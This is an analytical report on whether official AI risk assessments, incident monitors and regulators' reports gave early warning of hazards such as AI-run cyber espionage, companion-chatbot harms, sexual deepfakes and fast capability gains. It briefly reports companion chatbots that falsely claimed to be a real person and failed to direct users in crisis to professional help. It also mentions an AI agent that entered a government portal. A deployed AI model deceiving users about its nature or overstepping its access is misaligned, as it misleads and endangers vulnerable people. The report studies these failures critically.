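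The US Annual Threat Assessment focuses on the coming year, according to its February 2023 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2023). The news site ExecutiveGov (2024) includes AI-made computer viruses among the highlights of the 2024 edition and also mentions a warning about foreign states using generative AI to interfere in American elections. *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* (Taylor, 2024) quotes a more general concern that AI was spreading too fast for companies and governments to shape norms easily.

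In March 2025, the series came closest to an early warning of AI-run intrusion. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) judged that China's military "probably plans" to use language models to spread fake news, imitate people and "enable attack networks". Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign six months later.

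Only an intelligence agency is likely to make this kind of statement about intentions, but it is a weak hit because "attack networks" could mean groups of hacking agents or groups of fake social media accounts, and the rest of the sentence is about deception. Anthropic also linked the hackers to the Chinese state but did not name the Chinese military.

The next edition should have been stronger, because the campaign had been public for four months. But the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote only that AI could "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations" in its pages on the technology, and its pages on cyber threats don't mention AI. Fast publication was little help because the assessment left the hazard out. Its evidence cut-off was 14 March, four days before a Senate hearing on it, compared with a delay of about two months for the International AI Safety Report.

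The director's testimony at the hearing included more than the written assessment. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said AI would "likely accelerate" cyber threats. She cited an August 2025 operation in which attackers used an AI tool to extort governments, health services and religious institutions. She didn't mention the espionage campaign, which was more recent and more automated. Defense One (2026) called the extortion case "China-run", but Gabbard blamed no country in the statement as delivered.

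Defense One also noted that neither the 2026 edition nor the hearing meaningfully mentioned AI in election interference or disinformation, a prominent subject in 2024. The 2025 edition still described AI-generated news anchors in pro-Chinese propaganda. The threat may have shrunk, or the government's priorities may have changed, but the published assessment doesn't explain the omission.

*What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (Montgomery and Yang, 2026) criticises the assessment for its hedged language on specific cyber operations already under way, but praises its treatment of AI as something that makes adversaries' operations more powerful. That praise seems generous, given how little there is in the assessment about AI in cyberattacks.

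American analysts also have a seven-band probability scale, but a former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief estimates that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he had written or edited used it. The 2026 sentence about cyber operations uses "has the potential to" instead of a probability word. No outcome could prove that wording wrong, so the sentence counts as a bare mention on the grading scale.

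The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, reviews past incidents in its yearly Threat Landscape rather than forecasting. The October 2025 edition covered incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, and its main finding about AI concerned phishing. The Chinese campaign came after that period, so the earliest edition that could cover it was the next one, about a year after the campaign. Of these three series, the NCSC's was the first to address fully automated intrusion directly, in May 2025, though its analysts thought such intrusion unlikely.

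### What outsiders can check

Intelligence agencies can learn what adversaries want and which tools they use, but very little of that reaches the public versions of their assessments. The most detailed public evidence of AI use in real attacks came from Anthropic, which took about two months to publish its findings on the espionage campaign, while the NCSC left more than a year between its assessments.

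PHIA asks analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each assessment for audit, including evidence that contradicts their judgements. An auditor with a security clearance could check whether the evidence justified the term "unlikely". Other readers have to judge the agency by its record, which is short because only two of its AI assessments cover periods that have ended or nearly ended.

Secrecy is a particular problem when an agency dismisses a threat, because outsiders can't tell whether the agency could have detected it. Investigators examining a victim's network may see rapid, machine-like activity but often can't tell whether a person approved each step. Anthropic could tell because it had records of what the attackers asked Claude to do. No company would have had those records if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers. Without such records, the first fully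 automated attack could look much like earlier ones.

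## Incident counts and regulators' periodic reports

Incident monitors and consumer regulators usually learn of a hazard after it has reached the public, because they rely on news stories, complaints and tests of products already on sale. These sources are poorly suited to detecting a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, but they can reveal harm to ordinary users sooner than a yearly review of research, as they did with companion chatbots. The Dutch data protection authority published a test of these apps about a year before the 2026 International AI Safety Report discussed them, though almost two years after the press reported a first death linked to one.

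### How the OECD counts incidents

The OECD's monitor starts from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how language models then do most of the sorting:

1. The monitor takes in about 1,000 events a day that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related terms.
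2. A small language model discards the events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models repeat this for the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. If an event starts as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
4. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries and merges any that match.

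The OECD defines an incident as an event in which AI led to actual harm, such as an injury or a breach of someone's rights, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The counting process runs daily on events from the previous one to four days, so a story can enter the count within a week of reaching the press, faster than in any other recurring series.

By late November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,400 entries. It also shows that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news events.

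### What distorts the count

Even the rate of new entries is uncertain. The methodology page gives two daily averages, about 10 and about 30. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the 2025 rate at about 330 a month, which fits the lower average. The higher average may be more recent, but anyone who compared the two without checking would conclude that incidents had tripled.

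The method has also changed. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the older machine-learning techniques that the monitor used until November 2024. The OECD is now relabelling the old entries with language models, which should make the series more consistent but also means that the count for an earlier year may depend on when someone looked it up.

Press attention probably distorts the count most. The AI Incident Database, a separate research project, held a total of 1,140 incidents at a time when the OECD was adding that many every three and a half months. Both projects had the same world events to draw on, so most of the difference must come from their rules about what to include. Incidents' falling share of AI news is also hard to interpret. AI products may have become safer, but an increase in business stories about AI would also lower the share.

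An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage is rising for some, intermittent for others, and declining for others still. The paper measures coverage of each theme as a share of all reports, so that share can decline while the harm grows. If reports on a theme rose from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 2,000, its share would fall from 10% to 7.5%.

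The monitor relies on news stories and a model to interpret them. Its entries come from many countries, including South Korea, Brazil and Portugal, but AI systems perform much worse outside a handful of widely used languages, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The monitor is therefore more likely to miss or mislabel a harm covered only by a small local paper in a less widely used language.

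Stories covered over a long period inflate the count. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. A death, a lawsuit six months later and a settlement a year after that could become three entries, though the merging step should combine some of these duplicates.

The opposite problem is that one entry can stand for any amount of harm. A man's arrest over AI-made images of a child counts as one incident, and so does a chatbot that produces thousands of such images an hour.

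The OECD doesn't verify the stories. The summary of an entry from November 2026 dates a surge in South Korean data breaches to 2023, which is probably a language model's mistake. Another entry is classed as an incident because workers at the software company SAP supposedly lost their jobs, although SAP was only considering layoffs.

These faults matter less for early warning than the monitor's reliance on news reports, which better software can't fix. The count of harms can't rise until the news reports the first one. If the victim's family stays silent for eight months, the monitor will register the harm at least eight months after it happened.

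The hazard label covers events that have not yet hurt anyone, so it could in principle get around this, but it mostly records other people's concerns. Of 17 entries dated 26 and 27 November 2026, the monitor labelled ten as hazards, and six of those were warnings or forecasts, including those from the head of Germany's financial regulator, a Bank of Japan official and the Pope. If a large cyberattack hits German banks next year, the monitor will contain an earlier entry about the risk, but only because the regulator warned of it. The monitor is better for finding out how common a known type of harm has become and for giving evaluators incidents to check other reports against.

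### The Dutch authority's periodic report

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, has a wider range of evidence because it enforces privacy law and can test products itself. It intended the first edition of its risk report, *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023), to give a compact overview of risks and to propose policies. In the second, *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), it told readers to treat the report as work in progress that could contain errors.

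Each edition combines a survey of the previous half-year with a few themes. The third, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024), looked at how AI affects the information that voters receive. The fourth covered chatbot apps. The fifth, on emotion recognition, was published on 15 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection authority inquiry into artificial intelligence and algorithms*. The sixth covered recruitment. The survey relies on published research, press reports, court cases and market data, while the themes allow for original work. But a hazard gets close attention mainly when it is the theme, which may happen only once in several years.

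The AP also rates how well the Netherlands is controlling AI in nine areas, on a four-step scale: "on course", "needs attention", "needs increased attention" and "insufficient progress". The table combines the ratings from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025) and *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026).

| Area | February 2025 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/26 |
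| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grip on fast-changing technology | Increased attention | Increased attention | Increased attention |
| Understanding and control of new risks | Increased attention | Increased attention | Increased attention |
| National AI industry and research | Attention | Attention | On course |
| Public trust and knowledge | On course | On course | On course |
| Rules and powers for supervisors | On course | Attention | Insufficient |
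| Usable technical standards | Insufficient | Increased attention | Insufficient |
| Registration and transparency | Increased attention | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Sight of incidents and learning from them | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Risk management and auditing | Increased attention | Increased attention | Increased attention |

Five of the nine ratings never changed. The rating for supervisors' rules and powers changed the most, falling from best to worst in about a year as the Netherlands and other countries missed deadlines for enforcing the EU's AI Act.

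The sixth edition prints the previous rating next to the new one, with a sentence of explanation. This is better than the practice of the International AI Safety Report and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which leave readers to compare editions themselves. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that AI requires a higher level of control each year, so a country could improve steadily and keep the same rating of "needs increased attention".

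The nine ratings measure preparedness, so they give no information about particular hazards such as chatbots or deepfakes. The area most relevant to early warning, incidents, has had the worst rating every time. The authority says this is because incidents often stay hidden and organisations have done too little to prepare for upcoming reporting duties.

The AP sometimes publishes findings between regular editions. Before the 2025 Dutch parliamentary election, it asked four well-known chatbots for voting advice on behalf of invented voters whose views matched those of particular parties. The chatbots directed most left-wing profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing profiles to the PVV, and almost never recommended a centrist party. The AP published these results in a special issue and repeated its warning for the coming local elections in the sixth edition.

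The sixth edition also warned that AI agents could interact in ways that nobody intended and that don't serve the system's purpose. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority adopted report on systemic risks* (2026), the edition appeared on 5 March 2026, three and a half months before an OpenAI agent entered the Australian Medicare portal. The AP deserves some credit for describing the mechanism, but its examples were an agent that orders the wrong product, deletes data or pays the wrong person, which would not have led anyone to expect a break-in.

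### The indicators that financial supervisors lack

Financial supervisors can demand information from the companies they oversee, so they ought to be in a better position than a privacy regulator. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation (*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, 2025). Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data on AI every year, and none collected it more often.

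The FSB's report is unusually open about what supervisors can't measure.

| Vulnerability | What supervisors would like to know | What they can use for now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems at many firms trade in the same way | How the systems interact, and how they behave in stress tests | The number of firms using the same model, and statistical links between AI use and prices |
| Many firms depend on a few AI suppliers | How many critical services rely on each supplier | Surveys, few of which ask how critical a service is |
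| AI systems act outside legal or ethical limits | No specific indicator identified | Firms' lists of the models they use |

The first gap dates back to at least 2017, when the FSB pointed out how hard such correlations are to monitor. Eight years later, it still had no direct indicator. Researchers have found a partial substitute. In a paper that the FSB cites, they found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume and price swings, so some traders must be relying on it.

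Patent applications, which the FSB suggests as a proxy for AI adoption, can also mislead. The largest American banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related applications over ten years, but AI's share of their applications levelled off in the last three years, just as generative AI was spreading. A supervisor who watched only patents might have concluded that banks were losing interest in AI.

The FSB lists the OECD's monitor as one public source on cyber incidents involving AI. Because the monitor draws on news reports, some financial supervisors may be relying on information that newspapers published a few days earlier. The FSB also suggests analysing customer complaints, which it thinks could give the first signal of a rise in AI-related fraud.

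A list of missing indicators helps readers judge how much to trust a reassuring statement, though it gives no warning by itself. If a supervisor reports no sign that AI is making markets move together, the supervisor probably had no direct way to see one, given the indicators the FSB lists as missing.

### Chatbots, dependence and self-harm

The first death that the press widely linked to a chatbot became public in March 2023, when the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a character on the app Chai. In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida died after months of talking to a character on Character.AI. Most people heard of the case only when his mother sued the company on 22 October 2024, nearly eight months after his death. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI.

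Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported that month in "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI". They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users.

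The Dutch authority was already testing companion apps when the Florida mother sued. In one of the chats it published, from the day before the lawsuit, a tester asked a "therapist" character whether it was a person, and the chatbot replied that it was a "100% real live person".

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) tested nine of the most popular apps for friendship or mental health. It checked whether the chatbots were open about being AI, how they responded to mental health problems and what they did in a crisis. In the crisis tests, the user hinted at the danger through words or actions, or stated it outright, and the testers recorded whether the chatbot pointed to professional help. The AP found that the chatbots hardly ever did. Most also gave unreliable information and some were harmful, according to Dutch News' *Companion, therapy chatbots can be "addictive and damaging"* (2025).

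The results came out on 12 February 2025, 16 weeks after the "therapist" chat. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), the government's formal reply to parliament, confirms the publication date. The sixth edition dates the authority's warning about such apps to 2024. This may refer to an earlier statement, but an evaluator should use the date on which the public could read the results.

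Expert reviews came later. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published that February, noted that companion apps had tens of millions of users, a small share of whom showed signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people. A passing mention earlier in the series would count for little as early detection. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went further, reporting documented cases of serious harm, including death. It cited studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions, and reported that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship. It also noted that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as human contact.

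The table gives lead times in months, negative where the warning came late.

| Warning | First reported death, March 2023 | Lawsuit against OpenAI, August 2025 | Lawsuit by eight states, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch test, February 2025 | −22 | +6 | +20 |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | −34 | −5 | +8 |
| UN panel, July 2026 | −39 | −10 | +3 |

All three warnings were late when measured against the first harm, which is the fairest default benchmark, but they look early when measured against the states' lawsuit. Whichever event is used, the Dutch authority warned about a year before the safety report and more than 16 months before the UN panel.

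The test also found failures across nine apps, which suggested that the whole product category had a problem. Reports of a death could not provide that evidence, because a single death might be due to one badly designed product, or the user might have been in danger anyway.

It was less useful in practice than it could have been. IO+'s *AI chatbots jeopardize human connection* (2025) pointed out that the authority did not name the apps, so parents could not use the results to decide which ones to avoid. The government took more than six months to reply. In 2026, three years after the Belgian case, US state legislatures introduced about 100 chatbot bills, 16 of which became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026).

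Unlike most issuers, the AP followed up on its own warning. In the sixth edition, it reported that people seemed to be using chatbots more for friendship and mental support, that cases of psychosis linked to chatbots had increased, and that there were probably more incidents than were visible. It acknowledged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had changed their products, but doubted that the changes solved the underlying problems.

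### Sexual images of real people

AI-made sexual images have a much longer history. The word "deepfake" spread in late 2017, when Reddit users posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces added. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were pornographic and made without consent. The interim International AI Safety Report covered the harm in May 2024.

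The hazard also showed up in incident counts. By July 2025 the AI Incident Database held 190 deepfake incidents of all kinds, according to The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025), and since 2023 they had made up almost a third of each year's reports.

In late December 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok let users sexualise photographs of real women and children. TIME cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January 2026. An EU ban on "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying", December 2026).

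| Date | Warning or response | Lead time before the Grok case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Deeptrace's count | About 6 years |
| May 2024 | Interim International AI Safety Report | 19 months |
| July 2025 | Deepfakes at almost a third of yearly incident reports | 5 months |
| July 2026 | UN panel's first report | −6 months |
| December 2026 | EU ban applies | −11 months |

All of these came after the first victims in 2017, and even Deeptrace's count was about two years late. Several came before December 2025, when Grok, a mainstream chatbot attached to a social network with a vast audience, made such images easy to produce and spread. But they described a hazard that already existed, and a general warning about deepfakes gave little notice of that change.

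The Dutch authority did no better in this case. Its sixth edition came out more than two months after the Grok update, and its survey of visible trends said that deepfakes and harmful nude images were still very common and that governments were discussing regulation. Newspaper coverage would have given an official more information. Testing could have helped only if someone had tried the new version before its release, since at the rate given by TIME, Grok would already have produced thousands of images in the first hour.

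### Tests, complaints and court papers

Regulators who tested products found the chatbot problem before it appeared in the expert reviews. There is much less evidence that reading complaints helped anyone detect either harm early, and victims are more likely to complain about one than the other.

A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online knows she has been harmed, and in the Netherlands she can complain to the AP, according to a government answer to parliament published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. A rise in such complaints could be a useful indicator, although none of the AP's nine ratings tracks them. Other harms are less likely to lead to complaints. A user who has become dependent on a chatbot may not see the dependence as a harm. If a user dies, the family may not find the conversations for weeks, and would be unlikely to think of a privacy regulator first.

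Lawsuits did more than complaints or monitors to make evidence about the deaths public, because families could include the conversations in their court filings. The OECD plans to add court rulings and supervisors' decisions to its monitor, but filings would be more useful for early warning, since a ruling can take years and a case that settles may never produce one.

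## Forecasts and scenarios in official reports

Incident monitors detect a hazard after it has hurt someone, and testers detect it once a model has the relevant ability, so any earlier warning has to be a prediction. Official reports use trend extrapolations, experts' probability estimates, or scenarios, which describe several possible futures without saying how likely each one is. The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses all three in its section on AI capabilities by 2030. AI has already improved faster than forecast in the two predictions that are easiest to check.

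Each method has a weakness. Extending a trend requires choosing which past period to measure and assuming that the pace will hold. Experts can allow for a change of pace, but readers can't inspect their reasoning. Scenario writers avoid both problems, but only by not making a forecast.

### The FrontierMath forecast

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems vetted by more than 60 mathematicians. When it came out in 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. Bengio and colleagues included a forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled generalist forecasters. The experts gave a 50% chance that a model would reach 55% accuracy by 2027 and 75% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5 then scored about 25%.

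In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the best score had reached 88%. The panel's chart ends in spring 2026, so models seem to have passed both marks within four months of the safety report's publication, and possibly before it.

The comparison is fair only if both figures refer to the same test. Bengio and colleagues say the forecast concerns "undergraduate-level" problems, but elsewhere they put about a quarter of the problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. The panel's chart covers "Tiers 1-3". If "undergraduate-level" is a loose name for those tiers, the comparison is direct. If it means only the easiest quarter, models probably scored even higher than 88% on it. It is possible, but hard to believe, that all the wrong answers were in the easiest quarter, which would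 make the score there 13 out of 25, or 52%, just short of the 2027 mark.

Tool use is a bigger source of doubt, because neither group states whether the models could, for example, write and run a program to check an answer. Tools would have to add more than 33 points to account for models passing the 2027 mark of 55%, and more than 13 points to account for them passing the 2030 mark of 75%. Models have therefore almost certainly passed the 2027 mark, and very likely the 2030 mark.

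Calling the forecast an error would still be too simple, and the Brier score doesn't help to judge it, because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whatever happens. The size of the gap is more informative. The experts expected the score they were forecasting to rise by 20 points between 2027 and 2030, which was much too slow, as it rose by 69 points between January 2025 and spring 2026. Bengio and colleagues printed only the midpoint, so readers can't tell whether the experts thought 88% in 2026 was very unlikely or had hardly considered it.

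Like the date in the NCSC's forecast, "by 2027" could mean by the start or the end of the year. Models met the forecast at least seven months early on the first reading and at least nineteen on the second. The institute gave a clearer date when it forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

### The length of software tasks

The safety report's other checkable prediction extends METR's trend in software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a method similar to the AI Security Institute's for hacking tasks. METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, and has paid professionals to attempt most of them. The resulting time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone.

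Bengio and colleagues estimate that AI can complete 30-minute tasks with 80% success, and that this task length doubles every seven months. If the trend continues, they write, AI could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Elsewhere in the same section, they give 2027–2028 for tasks lasting several hours.

The table starts from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, a figure from *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. It compares the seven-month trend with a four-month one, the slow and fast ends of the UN panel's range.

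| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 to 4 hours |
| December 2027 | 7 hours | 53 hours | |
| January 2030 | 79 hours, or two working weeks | About 4,100 hours, or two working years | |

*Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End*, from gentic.news, reports the figure for Claude Mythos Preview. In early May, superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, predicted that the best model would reach a task horizon of three to four hours by the end of 2026. The best model did so that same month.

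The article is AI-written, so its figure needs checking. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the model's 50% horizon was probably about 16 hours or more. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, 5.5 times its 80% horizon. At the same ratio, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about three hours, which is consistent with the article's figure.

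AI could thus complete tasks of several hours about three months after the safety report came out, roughly a year earlier than the seven-month trend implied. Bengio and colleagues' prediction was not strictly wrong, because it was conditional on the trend continuing, and the trend sped up instead. But a minister planning around 2027 would still have had about a year less to prepare than expected.

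The seven-month doubling time was an average over 2019 to 2025. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, METR had mentioned in its original study that progress might have accelerated. The post puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months. It draws on METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more long tasks. METR published the revision five days before the safety report came out, after the report's evidence cut-off.

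There is a reasonable case for using the long-term average, because the recent trend depends on a handful of models and may be a fluke. The UN panel handles this uncertainty better by giving a range of doubling times, though the last row of the table shows that the range leads to widely different forecasts after four years.

*AI 2027*, an unofficial scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, came closer. It forecast an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. When GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes in August, tdko called this strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating curve. Mythos Preview then reached roughly four hours, about five months later than the scenario forecast and about a year earlier than the official trend implied.

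Individual forecasters have also been more open about their mistakes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra revisits her forecast that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February. Cotra warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally, but her post includes a date, a range and an admission that the forecast looked too low, which official reports seldom offer together.

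### How far to trust the trend

The time horizon is hardest to measure for long tasks, where it matters most. METR's revised set has 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the revised set as nearly saturated.

METR's estimate of the doubling time seems more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A reported horizon of three hours could then really be about one hour or seven. Such an error would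 shift the horizons of old and new models in the same direction, so it can't explain the growth.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises with length beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On this evidence, a forecaster extending the trend in 2025, when the horizon was 30 minutes, had a reason to expect a slowdown. The horizon grew faster instead, so the underlying improvement seems larger than the doubling time suggests.

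A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two horizon forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. For the *AI 2027* curve, the ratios were over 110. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

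This objection doesn't make the safety report's prediction any more accurate, because the prediction was explicitly about well-specified software tasks, which Bengio and colleagues themselves warned may overstate progress. The objection does limit what an official can conclude about jobs or research. It is weaker for hacking, because an attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, much as METR's software can check whether an agent has finished a task.

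*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on some abilities is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models do worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

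### What experts expected of virology

The Forecasting Research Institute had already seen experts misjudge the pace of AI progress in biology. Its study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to the study's summary memo, participants estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that risk would change if language models gained certain abilities or if certain safeguards were in place.

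One of those abilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched such a team. If an epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, that increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

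The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that models gained some of the abilities it asked about within months of the survey. The median respondent thought no model would match a team of virologists until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how human teams performed, and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the virologists. The typical respondent was therefore wrong by about five years, although many respondents were specialists in the subject.

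The survey's conditional forecast was more useful than its predicted dates. An official could have ignored the dates, watched for the ability, and treated its arrival as a fivefold increase in the experts' estimate of the risk, to 1.5%. This works only if the experts would still have given 1.5% had they known how soon the ability would arrive. They may have imagined it arriving alongside other advances, in which case the ability alone would justify a smaller increase.

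A later study gives some reason for caution. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did. After seeing the results, most participants in the forecasting study slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, presumably because the models had helped less than they had feared.

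So experts can underestimate how quickly models' test scores will rise while overestimating what people will be able to do with the models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because software can check their answers. Both of the safety report's predictions that progress overtook come from these fields. They are good evidence that official forecasts lag there, but weaker evidence about persuasion, biology and other fields where answers are hard to check.

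### Scenarios for 2030

For the same section, the OECD supplied four scenarios. OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) sets them out in full.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and correct its own errors, but struggles to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
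| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in cognitive work and pursues broad goals on its own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD's analysts judged all four scenarios for AI in 2030 plausible, and Bengio and colleagues repeated this without adding probabilities. The scenarios cover nearly everything from stagnation to machines that outperform people at thinking, so almost any outcome will resemble one of them, and nobody will be able to show that the OECD was wrong.

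Scenarios described only as "plausible" are weak warnings because they don't say how likely each outcome is. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent a £100 million loss if progress accelerates. It is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. "Plausible" could mean 5% or 50%, so a minister who reads the scenarios doesn't know whether to spend the money.

Bengio and colleagues could have cited a relevant probability. A few pages earlier, they describe a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. That scenario isn't identical to the OECD's fastest one, but readers would have learned that informed people thought something similar was unlikely, though far from negligible.

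Those odds probably look low now. In November 2026, METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the findings. Six years of progress in two would be a threefold speed-up, but relative to an earlier and probably slower period. The question is still open, and METR's estimate covers only one company.

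The stalled scenario has been the least accurate. In the OECD's version, progress hits fundamental limits after 2025, which did not happen in 2026. A defender could still move the stall to 2027 and keep most of the description, because it includes no criterion for when to abandon it.

British officials have used the same method for longer. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which the Government Office for Science prepared in 2023, includes research on public views of AI and five scenarios built around critical uncertainties, ranging from "AI Disappoints" to "Unpredictable Advanced AI". The office has since replaced the scenarios, with help from the AI Security Institute, because capabilities, investment and geopolitics had changed so much. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* adds that the future "may involve elements from all scenarios", which makes the set even harder to prove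 wrong. It also says that AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030, a claim that could turn out to be wrong.

Both British documents contain the standard reply to this criticism, which is that scenarios "are not predictions". Scenarios are meant to test policies. An official imagines a proposed rule operating in each future and looks for any in which it fails. A duty to report serious incidents would be useful in all four of the OECD's futures. But a rule that applies only to models trained with at least a certain amount of computing power could fail if developers learn to build equally capable models with much less. This exercise doesn't need probabilities, but it helps only if the scenarios include futures that most people think unlikely.

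The reply is good, and the experts' record strengthens it. If the OECD had assigned probabilities to its scenarios in 2025, it would probably have asked the same sort of people who expected 55% on FrontierMath by 2027. They might well have rated fast progress so unlikely that ministries stopped planning for it. An unweighted list at least kept fast progress among the scenarios under consideration.

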